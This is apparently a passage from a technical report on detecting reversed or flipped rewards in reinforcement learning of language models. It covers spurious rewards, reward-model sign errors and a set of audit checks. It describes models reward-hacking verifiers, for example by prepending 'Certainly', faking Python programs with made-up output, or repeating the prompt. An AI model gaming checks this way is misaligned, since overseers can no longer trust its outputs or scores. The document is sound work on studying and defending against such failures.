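| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (No training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

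When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put that word in front of mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. These fake programs always earned the full reward, while ordinary working earned it only when the answer was right, so the models switched to them and stopped solving the problems.

Youden's J was never negative in these runs. A verifier with a trigger word still accepts every right answer, so its Youden's J is 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot fall below zero. It also never scores a wrong answer above a right one; at worst, it scores them equally. Training can therefore reduce a model's accuracy to almost zero even when the reward doesn't reverse the order of any pair of answers.

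The initial value of Youden's J did not indicate that training would fail. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained OLMo model's responses, and accepting all of them gives an initial J of roughly 0.85. Yet OLMo ended with an accuracy of about 2% because it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a lower initial J of 0.5, but OLMo reached 87.4% accuracy with that reward.

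Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears at the start of training and by its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. "Reason step by" was common and had a conditional advantage of $-0.13$. "Let me verify" had a similar value, $-0.14$, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. Training eliminated it before the model could exploit it, and final accuracy was 89%. "To the result" was common but had a positive conditional advantage of 0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

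A low Youden's J is sometimes harmless. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, almost all correct answers initially failed and Youden's J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

### Reversed signs within a batch

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces reward hacking to advantages with the wrong sign. It also proposes a way to find the responses most at risk of this, based on how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign.

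Most reward models compute a score as $w \cdot h + c$, where $h$ is a list of numbers describing the response (its features), $w$ is a list of learned weights and $c$ is a constant. The advantage of response $j$ in a group is then

$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average features. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, which is at most the length of $\delta$ times the length of $h_j - \bar h$. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

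$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

The paper calls this the certified sign-preservation radius, $\Delta_j$. It is small if the advantage is small or if the response is far from its group's average. The training method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error to guard against. For example, a response with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 1 from the average has a radius of 2, and with $\epsilon = 1$ it keeps half its advantage. A response with an advantage of 3 at a distance of 6 has a radius of 0.5, so its multiplier is $-1$ and the method suppresses it, although its original advantage would have promoted it.

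In the eight-action example described earlier, ordinary training converged on the two actions that the learned reward wrongly ranks highest, and the true reward collapsed. The new method avoided these two actions because their features are very different from those of the other six, which makes their radii small despite their large advantages. A simpler method that applied one shared penalty to all the actions helped only partly.

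The researchers then trained language models to summarise forum posts and follow instructions, and used a stronger model to judge true quality. Their method had the highest win rate against human-written or reference answers in five of six experiments. In the summarisation experiment with the smallest model, it won 60.0% of comparisons, while the ordinary algorithm won 21.0%. In the one experiment where it did not come first, it won 66.0%, while a rival method won 78.3%. The researchers chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, which a developer without a trusted judge could not do.

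The smallest model's results show that a reward with the right overall sign can become less accurate late in training. Under the ordinary algorithm, the win rate rose from 15.7% to a peak of about 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%. Over the same period, the share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%. At 50% accuracy, half the pairs are reversed, so the factor $1 - 2f$ is zero.

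The radius cannot detect a complete reversal of the reward, because replacing $w$ with $-w$ negates $A_j$ but leaves $|A_j|$ and the features unchanged. Every response therefore keeps the same radius and multiplier, and the method would still apply its corrections to the reversed reward.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

The maths result mentioned at the start comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several deliberately poor rewards. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

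| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The incorrect-answer result looks as though a reversed reward worked almost as well as the correct one. But rewarding an incorrect answer is not the same as reversing the reward. A reversed verifier rewards every wrong answer, whereas a verifier with a wrong answer key rewards only the responses that match the key. Suppose that a model answers a question ten times. Three responses are right, one gives the wrong answer in the key, and six give other wrong answers. The advantages, before division by the standard deviation, are:

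| Responses | Correct key | Wrong key | Inverted verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 that matches the wrong key | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 6 other wrong answers | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The wrong key correctly gives the six other wrong answers zero, but it also gives the right answers zero. Youden's J is about $-0.14$ with the wrong key and $-1$ with the inverted verifier. If no response matches the key, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If 2% of responses matched the key and each group had eight responses, about 85% of groups would contain no match.

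Gupta and Joshi cite an example of the same effect. In one study that used the model's majority answer as the key, only 37% of the keys were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. Some keys collected as wrong can also be correct. In another study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were correct, because the official answers were incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise equivalent forms.

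This arithmetic explains why wrong keys need not be disastrous. It doesn't explain a gain of 24.1 points, because Youden's J is still slightly negative, or the gain from random rewards, for which J is zero.

### Explanations for the gains

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. With a typical limit of 20%, a piece with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before clipping stops the update. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase for that piece. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel, and the model does more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which seems to help it with maths.

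Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model's output more predictable under random rewards, but find that this alone does not improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, they consider the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and report gains in other model families. They propose instead that a strong model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes.

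Contamination is another explanation. If the test questions were in the model's original training data, any training that prompts the model to recall them will raise its score. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths contest. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards activate memorisation shortcuts already in the model, which would explain why a model that had memorised the answers didn't score well before training.

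Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. In a follow-up note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers report that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among those with discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat better prompting without training.

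Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence on random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems so that the model could not have memorised the answers. At an early stage, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly into the next stage, which used more selective and task-focused data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

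The eight runs behind that last average varied widely. Four rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for the gain. Across the twelve versions from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation by training two versions of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards, so the number of accidentally rewarded mistakes was the same for both. The later version still gained more on average, with gains of 4.5 points versus 0.6 on one set of responses and 13.7 versus 2.9 on the other. The gain must therefore depend on something about the model itself, not only on the quality of the answers it produces.

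In another experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to elicit a way of working that some random updates happen to strengthen.

The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. Contamination and a low starting score probably account for much of the Qwen result, but they cannot account for OLMo's gains on new problems. None of these explanations requires the reward to have the right sign. Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are purely random, replacing the verifier with any other does not change the probability of any possible training run. An inverted verifier is one such replacement, so a gain under random rewards is no evidence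 about whether the verifier's sign is right.

### Which results are evidence of a correct sign

The strength of the evidence depends on how far the gain from a correct reward exceeds the gain from a random one.

| Model and task | Gain, correct reward | Gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, end of main training stage, arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
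| OLMo-2, early in training, arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A gain of 60 points in the first setting would be strong evidence that the verifier favours right answers, since random rewards produced far smaller gains on average. A gain of 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be weak evidence, because an incorrect answer key produced almost the same gain. In the last setting, even a perfect verifier produces no visible improvement, so a flat result does not indicate the sign. One run is rarely enough because results with random rewards vary so much. Testing on a benchmark that the model cannot have memorised makes a gain more informative, as does testing a second model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

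Test scores must also come from outside the training code. An inverted verifier would have given Rad and colleagues' collapsed model a score of 99.84% instead of 0.16%. It would have given the untrained model about 87%, and such a high score before any training should arouse suspicion.

A gain in overall accuracy shows only that the reward has the right sign on balance. Lv and colleagues' model improved almost normally with the reward reversed on two fifths of its questions, so such a gain cannot rule out an error as small as the one in UltraFeedback, which affected about 3% of records.

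A fall in accuracy is more ambiguous than a large gain, because it could come from an inverted verifier, a trigger that the model has learned to exploit, or an ordinary reward model that has become unreliable. The timing helps somewhat. A reversed reward should lower true performance from the start, unless it produces gains of the kind seen with spurious rewards, so a long rise followed by a fall suggests reward hacking. An immediate fall is a reason to suspect a flipped sign, and even a short trial run can reveal such a fall. Checking how the verifier marks right answers helps separate a reversal from an exploited trigger, since an inverted verifier rejects them and Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier accepts them.

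## Checks that detect a reversed reward

The quickest check for a reversed reward compares the scores of two outcomes whose correct order is already known, such as a helpful answer and an insult, and needs no training run. Such an anchor pair can expose a joint flip, which usually goes undetected when two rewards from the same faulty code are compared with each other. Slower checks are useful mainly for catching what a few anchor pairs miss, especially partial flips and errors in the training update.

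### Anchor pairs

A person should choose the anchor pairs and write down which text in each pair should score higher. A numerical rating is a poor substitute because a script has to interpret it, and that script may contain the sign error.

One pair is not enough, since even a good reward orders some pairs wrongly. If a reward orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, the chance that a majority of $n$ independent anchors (with $n$ odd) gives the wrong direction is

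$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2}\binom{n}{k}a^k(1-a)^{n-k}.$$

If a reward ranks 80% of anchor pairs correctly, a majority vote over the anchors gives the wrong sign 5.8% of the time with 5 anchors and 2.0% with 9. Choosing easier pairs helps more than adding pairs. If the reward ranks 95% of the chosen pairs correctly, the vote is wrong only about 0.1% of the time with 5 anchors. These figures assume the pairs are independent, so five insults paired with the same helpful answer provide less evidence than five independent anchors.

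Checking a weak reward requires far more pairs. If the reward is right 55% of the time, its expected accuracy reaches the threshold of a one-sided 5% test for being better than chance at about 270 pairs, since $1.645 \times 0.5/\sqrt{270} \approx 0.05$. It passes the test only about half the time with 270 pairs, and needs about 620 for an 80% chance of passing.

Mistakes in the anchors' own labels matter too. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct, the expected agreement is

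$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2q-1).$$

If $a = 0.8$ and one label in ten is wrong, agreement falls from 80% to 74%, and the chance that 5 anchors give the wrong direction roughly doubles to 11%.

Reliable labels are hard to get when the question is difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from worse ones. Ten researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% on judgments that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Anyone choosing anchors for a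 sign check can apply the same filters and has little reason to include close calls.

Scoring the anchors at the point where the training loop receives its reward tests the labels, the loss and the code that reads the reward model's score. Scoring them directly with the reward model leaves that code untested. To test the update too, a developer can apply one small update using both responses of an anchor pair and check that the better response has become more likely relative to the worse one.

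Anchors detect a partial flip only if some of them fall in the reversed part. Choosing a few anchors from each dataset, annotation vendor and scoring script therefore detects more flips than drawing the same number at random. The anchors should also include terrible responses. The UltraFeedback error affected only the lowest scores, so a pair of decent answers would have missed it.

### Accuracy below 50%

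A reward that orders fewer than half of the pairs correctly may be reversed. It may also be a useless reward that fell below half by chance, or a decent one that fails systematically on one kind of pair.

The TASTE results include examples of the last two. A model's choices between proposals could serve as a reward for an automated researcher, so it matters whether a low score means that the choices are backwards. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between about 41% and 60% on 92 pairs. The lowest score is about 38 correct answers, and random guessing does that badly or worse about 6% of the time. A single model would need 36 or fewer correct answers (39%) to score significantly below chance in a two-sided 5% test. Testing 19 models makes the evidence weaker, because the worst of 19 independent guessers would score about 40% on average.

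This doesn't show that the lowest-scoring model has the right sign. Reversing the choices of the best model, Claude Fable 5, would lower its score from 60% to 40%, which is also hard to distinguish from guessing. A reversed judge as good as the human researchers would score about 23%, which would be easy to detect. So before interpreting a low score, it helps to work out what a reversed copy of a working reward would score on the same pairs. Strong reward models scored 76 to 78% on the UltraFeedback pairs where the published cost model scored 45.2%, so a reversed strong model would have scored 22 to 24%. The cost model scored lower than chance would explain, but still much higher than a reversed strong model would have.

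Fable 5's overall score also obscures a poor result on one subset of pairs. According to the forum post that announced *TASTE*, Fable 5 was correct on 69% (51) of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score of 60% is about 55 correct pairs, so it was correct on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Guessing would do that badly about 1.5% of the time.

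Baig and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to the prompt, which is not a sign error. The rubric told the human researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models saw the same rubric, but their explanations suggest that the prompt drove 42% of their predictions on same-prompt pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing all of Fable 5's choices would have been the wrong repair, because it would have fixed about 14 of those 18 pairs but left only 23 of the other 74 correct.

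The next step after a low score is to split the preference pairs by source, topic or length. A complete reversal pushes accuracy below 50% on every subset where the reward normally works, while a bias lowers it only on the affected subset. A partial flip in the code can look exactly like a bias, so telling them apart requires reading the code that handled the affected pairs.

Ties and response order can also push accuracy below 50%. If a reward gives equal scores to 20% of pairs and the code counts ties as errors, random guessing on the rest produces an accuracy of 40%. A language model judge that favours the first response will look reversed if the better one always comes second. Swapping the order changed some models' preference probabilities on TASTE by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

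### Damage tests

A damage test creates anchor pairs automatically. It makes an ordinary response worse in a known way, then checks that the score falls. For example, it might delete the second half, change a correct number, or swap in the answer to a different question. Because the correct order comes from the edit rather than a stored label, the test can detect a joint flip as well as a single one. A script can run it on thousands of responses.

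The large number of pairs makes this test better than hand-picked anchors at finding partial flips. Suppose a correct reward gives the damaged copy a higher score 10% of the time, and a bug reverses the reward on a random 3% of inputs. The failure rate rises to

$$0.97 \times 0.10 + 0.03 \times 0.90 = 12.4\%.$$

With 2,000 responses, that increase is more than three standard errors, but a reader would notice it only by knowing that the rate should have been 10%. Reading the failures doesn't require that baseline. The reversed inputs are 3% of all inputs but 22% of the failures, so someone who reads 50 failures should see about 11 reversed inputs. If those inputs share a source or a score range, the cause may be easy to find.

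The edit has to make the answer worse. Deleting half of a rambling answer can improve it, and a reward that correctly scores the shorter answer higher would then appear reversed. Scrambling the words produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable, as Ziegler and colleagues saw when they trained their model without a KL term. Small factual errors in fluent text avoid both problems, though a weak reward model may fail to detect them and give both versions nearly equal scores. It is safer to use several kinds of damage and look at the results for each separately.

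### Reading the highest and lowest scores

Sorting outcomes by score and reading both ends takes a few minutes and needs no labels. It was how Argilla found the UltraFeedback error.

When responses are very short, every possible response can be scored. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten published reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000.

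For the smallest model, the top of the list included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE", with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6. The bottom included "killers", "massacres", "murderers" and "Hitler", with scores of about −9.3 to −9.6, along with several slurs. The direction is clear from these words, because a reversed sign would make one of the bottom words the highest-scoring answer to the question.

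The same work shows why it is better to inspect the reward than the language model trained on it. The most probable first tokens of the fine-tuned language models were mostly common words such as "The" and "A", which can't be used to tell whether the reward is reversed.

The rewards were also compared with votes on EloEverything, a website where internet users choose between concepts, people and things taken from Wikipedia. The rewards broadly agreed with those votes, though with biases. Votes like these are good for checking a reward's sign because the code that trained the reward model never processed them.

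The correct ranking of tokens depends on the prompt. If the prompt had asked for the worst thing ever, a correct reward should put "massacres" near the top, and someone who read the list without the prompt would wrongly report a sign error. Individual entries can also mislead. "Pathologist" was among the lowest-scoring tokens for the smallest model, which is strange but not evidence of a reversed reward.

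Even a list that is not reversed can reveal a bad reward. The researchers found that some models gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people, and suggest that training against harmful text may have caused this. Flipping the sign would not repair such a bias. Reading only the highest and lowest scoring items also misses any error that affects only items in the middle.

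### Ranking whole outcomes

Hand-written rewards often add up several terms, each with its own sign. A useful check is to imagine a few complete outcomes, rank them by judgment, and compute the reward for each to see whether it gives the same order. Knox and colleagues proposed such a preference-order check for driving rewards in 2021.

Suppose a self-driving car's reward is 10 for arriving, −20 for crashing and −0.1 for each second. The first column lists three trips from best to worst. The other columns give each trip's total undiscounted reward, first as designed and then under three possible sign errors.

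| Trip | As designed | Everything reversed | Crash term reversed | Time term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 300 seconds | −20 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| Stays parked for 300 seconds | −30 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| Crashes after 20 seconds | −22 | 22 | 18 | −18 |
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The reward as designed has no sign error but still fails, because its weights mistakenly penalize a quick crash less than waiting. A wrongly ordered pair therefore shows that something is wrong with the reward, but not that a flipped sign is the cause.

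The last column is more worrying. With the time term reversed, the car would earn more by taking longer, yet all three trips are in the right order and the reward appears to have improved. Comparing two trips that differ only in duration exposes the error, since arriving after 600 seconds earns 70 and arriving after 300 seconds earns 40. A reward with several terms needs at least one such pair for each term, with the two trips differing only in that term.

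The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well a person's ranking of trajectories, or of distributions of trajectories, agrees with the ranking that a reward implies. Kendall's tau can illustrate this. The reward as designed has a tau of $2/3 - 1/3 = 0.33$ with the ranking in the table, and its reversal has a tau of −0.33. With only three outcomes, neither value is strong evidence. With five, a reward unrelated to the person's ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing the exact reverse order, so a tau of −1 would be good evidence of a reversal.

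This check detects a joint flip as long as the person ranks the outcomes directly. If the person instead rates them on a numerical scale and a script converts the ratings to a ranking, that script needs its own anchor pair.

### Negating the reward on purpose

Even a large test suite may contain no test that depends on the reward's sign. A suite that checks only whether the loss decreases, the variance is reasonable and the squared correlation is high will pass equally well with a reversed reward. Developers can test the suite by deliberately negating the reward and rerunning it. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect a reversed reward.

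This is a form of mutation testing, a method from software engineering. A tool makes a small change to a program, called a mutation, which counts as "killed" if at least one test fails. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to reinforcement learning in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*. Training is random, so one mutated agent may do worse than one healthy agent by chance. One of the rules they consider therefore compares a group of mutated agents with a group of healthy ones, and counts the mutation as killed only if the difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation in size.

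They also describe a simpler rule from earlier work, which divides the mutated agent's average reward by the healthy agent's and counts the mutation as killed if the ratio is below a threshold. Like the performance ratios described earlier, this rule fails when returns are negative, because a worse agent then gets a higher ratio and the mutation survives.

If a test trains an agent on a deliberately negated reward, it must score the agent with the original reward. Otherwise, the training and scoring rewards are both negated, and the test doesn't detect the change. Many sign tests need no training. Negating the reward function and scoring a handful of anchors takes seconds and gives the same result every time.

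Mutation testers often assume that tests which detect all the simple faults will also detect most combinations of them. Sign errors are an exception because they can cancel. The training pipeline described earlier has five signs (label, loss, score, KL term and update), so there are ten ways to reverse two of them:

| Signs reversed | Number of ways | Reward | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of label, loss and score | 3 | Correct | Penalty |
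| Update and KL term | 1 | Reversed | Penalty |
| Update and one of label, loss and score | 3 | Correct | Bonus |
| KL term and one of label, loss and score | 3 | Reversed | Bonus |

No test of the finished policy can detect the combinations in the first row, because the policy is correct. Only testing each step separately reveals them. They become dangerous when somebody fixes only one of the two errors. The second row probably explains OpenAI's GPT-2 incident. The other six combinations usually produce gibberish.

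Deliberately reversing some of the pairs shows how small an error the tests can detect. Suppose a suite requires a reward model's accuracy on 985 pairs to stay within two standard errors of its usual 77%. Reversing a share $f$ of the pairs lowers the expected accuracy by $54f$ percentage points. Two standard errors are 2.7 points, so the expected accuracy falls outside the allowed range only when $f$ exceeds 5%. The suite would probably miss an error the size of the one in UltraFeedback.

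Existing tools seem not to include a mutation that multiplies the reward by −1. Tambon and colleagues drew partly on earlier catalogues of real faults, but none of the operators they describe does this. The closest in name, "No Reverse", puts the received rewards in the wrong order in time, so the agent links each reward to the wrong action. Another operator changes the loss function, but they don't say whether this can include changing its sign.

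Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a larger catalogue in *μPRL* from 2,787 posts, issues and code changes on GitHub and Stack Exchange, 3.6 times as many as an earlier catalogue used. They derived 15 kinds of mutation, 8 of which their tool implements. The reward faults they describe include rewards that are too sparse, rewards that don't cover everything an agent might do, and missing or unnecessary scaling, but not a reversed sign.

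This is weak evidence that sign errors are rare. Thomas and colleagues focused on developers who use established software and excluded many of the mistakes people make when they write a learning algorithm from scratch. A minus sign is easiest to forget when writing from scratch. They also kept only Stack Exchange questions with an accepted answer, and a programmer who finds a missing minus sign will usually add it without asking anyone.

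Some of the listed faults can produce the same symptoms as a sign error. Potential shaping cancels only if the potential at the end of an episode is zero, and Thomas and colleagues found code that breaks this rule. For example, a good ending might earn 1 and have a potential of 0, while a bad ending earns 0 and has a potential of 5. Without discounting, the bad ending earns 5 after shaping and the good one still earns 1, so an anchor pair fails even though every sign is correct. Scaling can cause a real reversal. If a programmer divides rewards by their average instead of their standard deviation, every reward changes sign whenever the average is negative.

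### Trial runs and alarms

A short trial run tests all the signs at once, including the one in the update step. The developer trains for a small fraction of the planned time, then compares the result with the starting model using a score that the training code did not produce. For a chatbot, 50 blind comparisons may be enough. If people prefer the trained model 70% of the time when the reward is correct, a reversed reward should lower this to around 30%. The standard error for 50 comparisons is about 7 percentage points, so both results would be nearly three standard errors from an even split.

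Some models improve under almost any reward, which makes a single trial hard to interpret. Running a second trial with the reward negated solves much of this problem but doubles the compute. If the reward has the right sign and the run is long enough to have an effect, the first model should improve and the second should get worse. If both improve, the gains don't depend on the reward's direction, so they can't be used to check the sign. If only the negated run improves, the original sign is probably wrong. Results vary between runs, so a small difference between the two trials is a reason to repeat them.

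Problems can also begin after a successful trial, for example when someone edits the reward code and restarts the run. To catch them, an alarm measures performance independently at regular intervals and automatically pauses training if performance falls too far. Unlike a stop cord, an alarm doesn't need someone awake to read the output.

The threshold needs care because frequent checks produce false alarms. If training has no effect on performance, 20 independent checks at the 5% level will raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Requiring a fall of three standard errors reduces this to about 3%. On 200 questions with a starting accuracy of 20%, three standard errors are 8.5 points, so the run would stop when accuracy fell to 11.5%. In the earlier example of KL-penalised training with a completely inverted verifier, this alarm would stop the run with a weak penalty, where accuracy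 fell from 20% to 3%, but would probably miss the run with a strong penalty, where accuracy fell only to 17%.

An alarm on the training reward is no substitute, because that number rises even when the reward is reversed.

### An audit of the four responses

In the four-response example, the learned reward is $L = (3, -1, 1, -3)$ and the true reward is $T = (3, 1, -1, -3)$. Suppose a developer has a reward model that may be either $L$ or $-L$. The developer doesn't know the values of $T$ but can judge individual responses by reading them. If the model is $-L$, the bug that flipped its sign has also reversed the developer's test set.

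| Check | Result for $L$ | Result for $-L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs correct on the test set | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Anchor: A should beat D | Passes | Fails |
| Anchor: B should beat C | Fails | Passes |
| Highest-scored response | A | D |
| Score of A after damage | Falls from 3 to 1 | Rises from −3 to −1 |
| Log odds of A over D after one small update | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mean human rating after a trial run | 1.7 | −1.7 |

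The test set cannot detect the flip here because the flip affects the test set too. The anchor pair A and D gives the right answer. The anchor pair B and C gives the wrong one, but it is the only one of the six pairs that $L$ orders incorrectly, so a majority vote over any three pairs is right.

The damage test assumes that $L$ gives a shortened copy of A a score of 1. The update starts from equal probabilities and uses a step size of 0.1, so the earlier pushes of 0.75 and −0.75 move A and D apart by $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$. The trial run uses $b = 2$ as before, and its ratings are on the scale of $T$. Individual ratings under the trained policy have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.4, which is small enough to distinguish an average of 1.7 from the starting model's average of 0.

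$L$ still contains a partial flip, because its values for B and C have the wrong sign, and most of these checks do not detect it. Even the trial run hardly shows it, since training on $T$ would have given an average rating of about 2.0 instead of 1.7. Separating these averages by two standard errors would take about 270 rated responses from each policy, and in practice nobody would have the policy trained on $T$ to compare with. The anchor with B and C, which was misleading about the overall direction, is the only check in the audit that points directly to the remaining error.

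The final table lists which flips each check can detect. It leaves out mutation testing, which shows whether the other checks work.

| Check | Single flip | Joint flip | Partial flip | Common ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pairs | Yes | Yes, if a person labels them directly | Only if the anchors include reversed inputs | Too few pairs, close calls |
| Accuracy on a test set | Yes | No, if the same code made its labels | Only if large, or visible in a subset | Noise, ties, order effects |
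| Highest and lowest scores | Yes | Yes | Only if it moves items to the ends | Ignoring the prompt |
| Damage test | Yes | Yes | Often, if somebody reads the failures | Edits that improve the response, unnatural text |
| Ranking outcomes | Yes | Yes, if a person ranks them directly | A reversed term, if one pair isolates it | Wrong weights that look like a wrong sign |
| Trial run | Yes | Yes, if the score is independent | Only if it affects overall performance | Gains under any reward, strong KL penalty |
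| Alarm during training | Yes, after some damage | Yes, if the score is independent | Only if it affects overall performance | False alarms, slow or small declines |
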